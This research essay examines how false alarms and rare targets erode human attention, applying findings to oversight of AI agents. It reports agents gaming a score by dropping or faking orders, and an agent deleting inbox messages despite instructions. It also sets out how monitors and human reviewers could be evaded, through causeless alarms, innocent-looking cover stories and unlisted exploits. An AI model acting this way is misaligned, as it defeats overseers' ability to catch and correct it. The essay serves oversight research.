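People can pay less attention to a warning simply because they have seen it before, even if it isn't false. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition.

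Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, combined a laboratory study with a field experiment because a change in brain activity doesn't prove that people will behave less safely. In the laboratory, they used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week and recovered only partly between days. In the field, people installed phone apps over three weeks and became less likely to heed warnings about the apps' access to private data. In both studies, the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

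That last result suggests that people habituated to the warnings rather than discounting them as unreliable. Habituation helps an adversary because it weakens attention even to warnings whose reliability nobody has had a chance to judge. But attention partly recovers between days, so the cover may be weaker after a break.

### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers also get many false or unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of the low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

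Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts. Of these, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts had made controllers complacent, centres with higher rates should have had slower responses and more neglected true alerts. Controllers at these centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five facilities and reported a similar result.

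*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Whether a lack of response is dangerous depends on whether the alert was true and what the controller had already done, so a simple count of ignored alerts can make the problem look more serious than it is.

Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The controllers could follow the traffic themselves, so they didn't need the alert to discover the danger.

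The exception is more worrying because it occurred where alerts should be most useful. When conflicts were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system's silence and complied less with its alerts. If reviewers of AI agents behave similarly, false alarms would do the most harm with complicated actions that the reviewer can't easily follow.

Pilots may also respond differently from controllers. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to nearby traffic. When the display was more prone to false alerts, they complied with the alerts less and did better at the flying task. They seem to have given that task the attention that the alerts would have taken, as Manzey's students did with their sums.

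In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a far less reliable system in West African upper airspace. It raised 315 alerts over 11 months, and 313 were false. In 229 cases, the system had treated two tracks of one aircraft as two aircraft. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed the alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they simply suppressed them.

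None of the 315 alerts involved an incident, but only two were true, so this is very weak evidence that suppressing alerts was safe. The controllers also had other, more accurate tools for predicting conflicts. And the survey recorded what controllers said they did; they may have been less careful in practice.

### Why driving studies disagree

In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator that warned them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Each driver received two true alerts and one false one. Half received the false alert first, and half received it between the two true ones.

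| Order of alerts | Delay to the first emergency vehicle | Delay to the second emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| False, true, true | 8.45 seconds | 3.95 seconds |
| True, false, true | 1.58 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The group whose first alert was false delayed about five times as long at the next real alert as the other group did. By the final alert, when both groups had experienced one true and one false alert, the difference had almost disappeared. One real alert was therefore enough to undo most of the effect of the early false one. When misconduct is rare, reviewers see few real cases that could correct their expectations in this way.

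In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) gave people many more alarms. In their first experiment, 46 licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and reported which side a hazard was on. Every video contained a hazard, and 80% of the videos in the main block included a series of beeps. The beeps sped up people's responses, even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard began.

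In the second experiment, 48 other drivers watched videos, only half of which contained a hazard, and some beeps were false alarms. The system was correct, whether it beeped or not, in 80% of trials for one group and in 50%, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps. The first group seems to have ignored the system as completely as the second.

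Other simulator studies have found that drivers benefit from warnings even when more than 20% are false. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter more than the rate. Several of the earlier studies had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while theirs had at least 20. If the number does matter more, an alert system could lose its influence the longer people use it, even if its precision never changes.

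They also point out that drivers tolerate an "unnecessary" alarm, one for which they can see a plausible reason, such as a car that nearly pulled out, better than a false one. Drivers who see no reason for an alarm are more likely to conclude that the system is broken. An attacker who wanted to discredit a monitor would therefore do better to trigger alarms with no apparent cause, while one who wanted to avoid suspicion might prefer alarms with an innocent explanation.

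Song and Wolfe's drivers may not have needed the beeps. They located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Ignoring an alarm does little harm if the danger is easy to see. The videos also lasted only a few seconds, and a tired or distracted driver might have benefited more from the beeps.

### What a quick check changes

Unlike the controllers and Song and Wolfe's drivers, who could look for the danger themselves, students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had only the light as evidence about a container. The researchers then ran three more experiments in which students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty.

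| Experiment | Students | Time needed for a check | When only 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | No check possible | Students responded to about 16% of alarms |
| Second | 80 | About 8 seconds | Students checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90% |
| Third | 60 | About 14 seconds | Students still checked most alarms, though one of 12 ignored more than 80% |
| Fourth, with an extra task | 60 | Same check as in the second | Students ignored most alarms, and three of 12 ignored more than 90% |

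In the second experiment, letting students check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Students kept checking even when nine out of ten alarms were false. Those with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were true 70% of the time. Students were more likely to comply without checking when their alarms were more reliable.

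The students were more willing to risk reworking a good container than letting a faulty one through, although they lost the same number of points for either error. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when 90% were false, they seldom accepted a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through. Manzey and colleagues offer several explanations. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, and people may feel less responsible for an error if they followed an alarm than if they ignored one.

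Checking reduced the number of chemical orders students completed. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders in the second experiment, compared with about 75 in the first. Nearly doubling the time a check took didn't change their behaviour much. But the extra task in the fourth experiment brought back the cry-wolf effect when 10% of alarms were true. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

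This probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. False alarms are dangerous when the alarm is someone's main source of information or when checking it competes with too much other work, but much less dangerous when people have the time and means to check quickly. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Weibull's drivers could look in their mirrors and were still slow after a false alert.

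The image in these experiments was always accurate, and no one had tried to make a faulty container look good. A reviewer who checks an AI agent's actions may find only records and explanations that the agent produced. The experiments don't show that people would keep checking if the checks were slow and inconclusive, or that checks would catch someone who had prepared for them.

### Rare targets without any alarms

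The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, doesn't depend on a history of false alarms. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

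*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the effect in professionals too. 125 new US airport screeners took the test as part of their final evaluation. They detected threats better when half of the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. The screeners received feedback on their answers only in the block with many threats, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference.

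In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

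Since the cancers were the same, harder cases can't explain the difference. But the radiologists in the later session could tell they were in an experiment and may have searched more carefully. The laboratory studies are therefore better evidence that rarity itself matters, while the mammogram study shows how large the combined effect of rarity and effort can be in practice.

### A shifted criterion

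People could miss rare targets more often because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity, or d′) or because they need more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). The evidence mainly supports a change in criterion. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that a criterion shift could explain the extra misses without a change in sensitivity. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually raised and lowered the share of images with a target over 1,000 trials. People's criterion changed with that share, but their sensitivity didn't. When 98% of images contained a target, people made more false alarms, as expected if their criterion had shifted in the other direction.

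An older result from *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) also fits. Fourteen readers examined chest images while the share with an abnormality varied from 2% to 28%, and this variation had no significant effect on accuracy. But the accuracy measure combined hits and false alarms across many possible criteria for reporting an abnormality, so it wouldn't detect a change in the criterion alone.

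Some shift is sensible, because the best criterion rises as targets become rarer. When half of the images contain a target, an imaginary observer with a d′ of 3 would miss about as many targets as Wolfe's volunteers did. If this observer considers misses and false alarms equally bad, we can use the earlier rule for the best criterion (harmless cases / targets = e raised to the power d′ × c) to calculate how many targets the observer would miss at lower prevalence.

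| Share of images with a target | Misses by Wolfe's volunteers | Misses by the imaginary observer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

The comparison is rough, because the volunteers' d′ may have differed from 3. But it shows that people can miss 30% of rare targets without being careless. A perfectly attentive observer who cared equally about misses and false alarms could miss even more. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with bombs and cancers.

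The criterion is only part of the explanation, because Wolfe and Van Wert found that people also stopped searching sooner when targets were rare. Someone who stops early may never look at the target, so telling them to be more suspicious of what they see wouldn't fix this problem.

People sometimes miss a rare target because they press the usual "absent" key too quickly, even though they have seen it. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often caught these mistakes when they could correct their previous answer. *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that in harder searches resembling luggage screening, people still often missed rare targets when they could correct their answers.

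Researchers know less about what happens when rare targets and false alarms occur together. Song and Wolfe note that it is unclear how a hazard's rarity affects people's willingness to act on a warning. At least half of the videos in their experiments contained hazards, a far higher rate than drivers encounter on the road.

### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. People in this group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

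The same thing happened with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifted in favour of answering "threat", whereas the searchers' had shifted in favour of "harmless".

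Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback could explain much of the conflict. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target as targets became rarer. Without feedback, they tended to call more ambiguous items targets, as in the original experiments.

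Feedback can't be the only difference, since the airport screeners received none while threats were rare and still missed more of them. They were searching cluttered images for objects with a fixed definition. A screener can overlook a gun, but the rarity of guns doesn't change what counts as one. Levari's participants saw each dot clearly and only had to decide whether to call it blue.

A reviewer of an AI agent's work may have to find sabotage hidden in a long record and also classify questionable shortcuts, which may be easy to see but hard to judge. If both effects carry over to this work, rare misconduct could make reviewers overlook well-hidden sabotage and judge harmless shortcuts more strictly. The extra false positives would mean that a smaller share of the cases they pass on are real, giving the next reviewer more reason to dismiss those cases.

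## Do people who review AI agents become less careful?

As people gain experience reviewing AI agents, they tend to approve more of the agents' work. It is harder to tell whether they also examine it less closely. Laboratory findings on false alarms and rare targets make this plausible, but even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more work if the agents improved.

### Eleven thousand code reviews

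Coding agents usually submit their changes to software as "pull requests", which a person can approve, comment on or send back. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests that five AI coding agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten of them. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

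The approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each reviewer's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose gradually from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last tenth, so even then most reviews didn't end in approval.

Reviewers who were paying less attention might have written vaguer comments. Yu and colleagues measured four features of 10,104 comments: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment pointed to specific code, and whether it contained something the author could act on. None of the four declined steadily with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

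Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but the direction of the change varied between reviewers. Approval tended to change before how technical the comments were, so comments would be a poor early warning of changes in approval.

The comment measures have a large gap, though, because someone who approves a pull request without opening it probably writes no comment. The comments that remain could stay just as good while the reviewer examines less and less, so the flat results are only weak evidence that reviewers stayed careful.

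### Four reasons for approvals to rise

Let q be the share of submissions with a fault serious enough to block them, s the share of sound submissions that reviewers approve, and m the share of faulty ones they approve (the misses). Then:

approval rate = (1 − q) × s + q × m

Yu and colleagues could observe the approval rate but none of the three quantities behind it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

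| | Faulty submissions (q) | Sound ones approved (s) | Faulty ones approved (m) | Approval rate | Faulty ones approved per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | 60% | 70% | 4% | 30% | 24 |
| Later, if agents improve | 51% | 70% | 4% | 36% | 20 |
| Later, if reviewers stop quibbling over sound work | 60% | 86% | 4% | 37% | 24 |
| Later, if reviewers miss more | 60% | 70% | 14% | 36% | 84 |

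The approval rate rises by about the same amount in all three cases, but reviewers let through more faulty work only in the last one.

The real rise in approvals could come from less careful reviewers or from better agents. If all the agents had improved together, the calendar date should have predicted approval. When Yu and colleagues included the date in their analysis, it made almost no difference, but a reviewer's experience still mattered. Date and experience are hard to separate, though, because they rise together for any one reviewer. Agents may also improve at a different pace in each project, for example as developers write better instructions for them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as a cause.

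The submissions may also have become easier to review. People learn which jobs an agent does well and can give it more of those. The effect of experience remained after controlling for the number of lines changed, but line count is a crude measure of difficulty. A one-line change to a payment system can be harder to judge than a thousand lines of routine tests.

Approval of human-written pull requests showed no clear trend over the same months, so reviewers didn't become more lenient with everybody. They may have become more lenient with agents in particular, perhaps with good reason. A reviewer who has seen an agent handle fifty similar changes correctly can sensibly spend less time on the next one. In an interview for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

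Reviewers who check an agent less closely because it has been reliable may be using their time well, but an attacker who takes over that agent gets the same cover as if the reviewers had been careless.

### What would tell them apart

Yu and colleagues consider the rate of defects found after approval the clearest test, but their data didn't include it. The share of approved changes that later turn out to be faulty should grow if reviewers have become careless, and stay level or fall if agents have improved.

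Defects can take time to surface after review, and some never do. Researchers could measure m more directly by planting faults of known difficulty throughout a reviewer's career and counting how many get through. They could estimate q by asking fresh reviewers to judge a mix of early and late submissions without knowing the dates. Giving old and new agents the same tasks would help separate improvements in the agents from changes in how hard the work is.

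To judge whether the trust was justified, an organisation would also need to know how much harm the extra misses caused and how much time the lighter checking saved.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly propose planting known errors and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also warn that employers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance, and that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target.

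Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work that helped people find errors faster, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It also made them more confident, so a reviewer's greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean the review is better.

### Permission prompts

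Code review happens after an agent has done its work, while permission prompts come earlier, when the agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The rise may not mean much, because the agent, its users and their settings all changed in the meantime.

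A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless either. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects only to danger will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking reflexively, and points out that they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. The higher rejection rate shows that users read plans, but it is weaker evidence about how they treat approval prompts.

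The steps users take to avoid prompts are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These settings automate the habit of dismissing prompts, so nobody is asked to approve any dangerous command they cover.

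Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. New users approve all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's data. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reposted, Anthropic describes trust building steadily but notes that manual approval was the default. Some of the change may therefore come from people who had always wanted more automation and later found the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

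Some users say they have become less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully. People may not notice or admit their own lapses, so the true figures could be worse.

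The survey also suggests that read-only requests get the least attention. About 77% of respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This approach suits the risk of a clumsy agent breaking things better than the risk of theft, because an agent can collect confidential information without changing any files.

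Sometimes even a careful reader couldn't make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects of the command clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. If reading prompts carefully rarely helps, people will probably stop doing it. (These are reported problems only, so they can't show how often approval goes wrong.)

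People may not judge each request better when they receive fewer of them. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven excessive actions. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received only about 11 prompts each, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

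The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the second group saw these actions only where they had chosen the rule "ask". Some participants may also have wanted the extras, such as $12 travel insurance. Sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to reveal much about habits. But the 40% shows that people can approve many unrequested actions without months of practice.

### One dangerous command

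Anthropic has also directly measured how often reviewers miss dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

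Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is close to the evidence needed to establish the threat, but it has several weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through everything may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case the late group was less careful to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in that group. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether they became more willing to approve prompts in general or worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

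Tiredness could also explain the decline, as it does for the simulated reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly. It published the results to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts by default.

I would be more worried by the starting point than the decline.

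The testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so an attacker would hardly have needed to wait for them to get used to the prompts.

Anthropic's experiment measured how much misconduct people missed as their exposure grew, but only within a single session. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for months but didn't measure misses. None of the studies described here measured misses over months, so they can't show whether people miss more after a year of supervising agents than in their first week.

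### Practice with feedback

Reviewers can also improve. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed visibly, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

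Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. They then learned how their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the remaining tasks. Practice and suspicion may each account for some of the improvement, since one participant said that the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may take months to surface.

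The extra vigilance may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an agent might regain a reviewer's trust by completing one task correctly.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was a general check that couldn't have exposed the problem. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect and misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer who judged these reviewers by their activity or confidence would have overlooked most of the failures.

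### Can interruptions replace approvals?

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps by hand than new users, but they interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder, new users interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some increase in interruptions is expected anyway, because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it.

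A reviewer who follows an agent's whole job has a better chance of noticing some violations than one who approves each step separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, an agent might have permission to read customer records, write summaries and update a public web page. Each request looks fine, but the agent could combine them to publish private data.

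But a user who interrupts an agent may be too late to stop it deleting files, whereas a permission prompt blocks an action until someone answers. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

The user also needs a reason to interrupt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily noticed visible failures but missed most silent defects, and a misaligned agent that hides its actions would try to keep its failures silent. The 9% figure also doesn't show how many interruptions were related to misconduct, since some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted. Interruptions can therefore replace approvals for mistakes that are visible and reversible, but they are a poor substitute when an action is permanent or the agent conceals its purpose.

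### What security analysts mean by "false"

Security operations centres, whose analysts watch organisations' networks for attacks, have struggled with unreliable alerts for much longer than anyone has supervised AI agents. In 2022, Alahmadi and colleagues published interviews with analysts under the title *99% False Positives*. Analysts often call an alert false when it correctly reports harmless activity, such as the company's own maintenance software scanning every computer on the network at 2 a.m. The 99% figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the detection software is nearly always wrong.

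*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites these interviews and a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues for the finding that analysts rationally learn to ignore kinds of alerts that harmless local behaviour explains. More accurate detection wouldn't remove these alerts, because the software has already detected the behaviour correctly. Someone has to supply the missing context, such as the maintenance schedule.

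Correct but harmless alerts also give an attacker better cover than random errors would. An intruder who scans the network at 2 a.m. will trigger the same alert as the maintenance software, and analysts already have an innocent explanation for it. The intruder would find it much harder to imitate a random glitch. The same applies when an AI agent deletes backups, because the alert is correct whether or not anyone wanted them deleted.

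*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Many of the rest may have been accurate alerts about harmless activity. According to the survey, analysts cope with so many alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. It warns that sophisticated attackers could exploit the resulting blind spots.

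There is less evidence on how much accuracy analysts lose. The survey defines the loss as:

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Q(t) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly after working for a time t, so an analyst who drops from 90% to 80% during a shift has lost ten percentage points. The survey's evidence that false alarms cause such a decline comes from analysts' own perceptions in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews and from similar reports by practitioners. Few of the 87 core studies it reviews come from real operations.

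Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are this rare, since an analyst who started dismissing every alert could become more accurate. A centre would need to track the share of real attacks that its analysts dismiss. But if one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who handled 100 alerts a day would see a real one only about every 100 days.

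## Can an AI monitor learn to dismiss real misconduct?

An AI monitor can develop a habit of dismissing warning signs even though it doesn't get tired or bored. Its owners can cause this by raising the threshold for an alert after users complain, or by writing an exception into its instructions. They can also train it on reviewers' past verdicts or let it look up how reviewers decided similar cases. A long stretch of harmless activity can also affect its next verdict. Researchers have measured parts of these processes, though often in tasks such as refund decisions. The most worrying possibility is a loop in which a monitor trained on reviewers' mistakes stops showing them similar cases. The case for this loop rests mainly on reasoning and on evidence from other fields.

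AI models can dismiss real attacks even without such a history, and a habit of dismissal would add to these errors. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts from a system that detects network attacks. It closed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of a real attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected from the analysts' queue.

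### Thresholds and written exceptions

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and raise an alert if the score exceeds a cut-off. Users complain about false alarms, but nobody complains about a miss they don't know about, so complaints mostly push the cut-off up. If backup deletions usually score just above the old cut-off, raising it slightly removes nearly every alert about them.

Changing a monitor's instructions can have a similar effect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports five pre-registered studies, each planned before its data existed. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see a score for the share of orders marked complete. It could inflate this score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. The monitors had to tell this cheating apart from honest failure.

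The agent tried to cheat in 14 of the first 60 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane left the other two out of the comparison. The small monitor was Llama 3.1 8B, and the stronger one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Monitor | Definition of cheating in the prompt | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Two listed actions only | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
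| Small | Anything that raises the score without real progress | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Stronger | Two listed actions only | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Stronger | Anything that raises the score without real progress | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

With the first prompt, the small monitor missed one cheating run, but 24 of its 37 alerts were false. With the second, all four of its alerts were true, but it missed ten cheating runs. A team that judged the monitor by complaints about false alerts would prefer the second prompt.

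The prompts mostly changed how much evidence the small monitor required. If we count only honest failures as harmless cases, its signal detection criterion c rose from about −0.7 with the first prompt to 1.4 with the second. Its d′ was about 1.1 with the first prompt and 1.7 with the second. (These estimates add half a case to each count, because d′ has no finite value when the false positive rate is zero.) With only 14 cheating runs, the difference in d′ could easily be chance, and by Kezendirane's own measure, the monitor separated cheating from honest failure slightly better with the first prompt.

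The stronger monitor raised far fewer false alarms with either prompt. With the second prompt, it ranked a cheating run above an honest failure with an inflated score about 80% of the time, but the 95% interval is wide, from 66% to 93%.

Kezendirane wrote the prompts to compare monitors, without any user complaints to address. The results therefore show how much a prompt's wording can change a monitor's behavior, but not how often companies make such changes.

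### An exploit that nobody had listed

The first prompt also defined manipulation as only the two listed actions, which exempted every other kind of cheating.

Kezendirane tested this with a third way to inflate the score, which no prompt mentioned. The agent raised the share of completed orders by adding orders that weren't part of the task and completing them. The stronger monitor flagged none of the first 5 such runs and none of 25 more in a replication, whichever prompt it had. Yet it usually described what had happened correctly, and 82 of its 100 explanations in the replication mentioned the extra orders.

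Under the first prompt, the monitor was following its instructions. But the second prompt covered this behaviour, and the monitor still classed it as incomplete work. Removing a bad exception may therefore not be enough. All 30 runs followed the same script, so they are close to repeated tests of one behaviour.

The small monitor flagged all 25 replication runs when it had the first prompt and the full log of actions, and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But all its explanations falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked that claim might reasonably dismiss a true alert.

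### How reviewers' mistakes could train a monitor

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts about agents that delete backups. Ten of them flag real misconduct, but reviewers recognise only six and dismiss the other 994 alerts. If the company then trains the monitor on these verdicts, four cases of real misconduct will be labelled harmless in the training data.

Four wrong labels among 994 may do little damage if the cases have nothing in common. But suppose that in all four the agent said it was freeing disk space, as agents also did in 200 of the harmless cases. The training data then contain 204 alerts with this explanation, all labelled harmless, and the retrained monitor stops flagging them. If the same activity happens again the next month, the results look like this:

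| | Original monitor | Retrained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 796 |
| Real cases among the alerts | 10 | 6 |
| Cases that reviewers confirm | 6 | 6 |
| Alerts that reviewers record as false | 994 | 790 |
| Precision according to the records | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| Share of the ten real cases that raise an alert | 100% | 60% |

The company sees recorded false positives fall by about a fifth, precision rise, and reviewers confirm as many cases as before. It cannot see the last row of the table, because nobody knows that there were ten real cases.

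The new monitor may even seem to follow a sensible rule. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, examining the disk-space alerts is worthwhile when at least 1% of them are real. About 2% were real, but the recorded figure was zero. Even if reviewers had recognised two of the four real alerts, the recorded figure would have been just under 1%.

In the first month, the retrained monitor misses nothing that reviewers would have caught, since they had already missed those four cases. But it also no longer flags similar cases later, when a more careful reviewer, or the same one on a better day, might have noticed them. An investigator who looks back through old alerts won't find them either. An adversary who claims to be freeing disk space no longer needs an inattentive reviewer, because no reviewer sees the case.

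The loop does the most damage when reviewers consistently miss the same kind of misconduct. If they instead had a 60% chance of recognising each real case, independently of the others, they would miss all four disk-space cases only about 2.6% of the time. But if a kind of misconduct had occurred only once, there would be a 40% chance that the training data contained no correctly labelled example of it.

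A language model has also learned something about misconduct before a company trains it on verdicts, so it might keep flagging the disk-space cases despite the wrong labels. How much training it would take to override that earlier learning is an empirical question.

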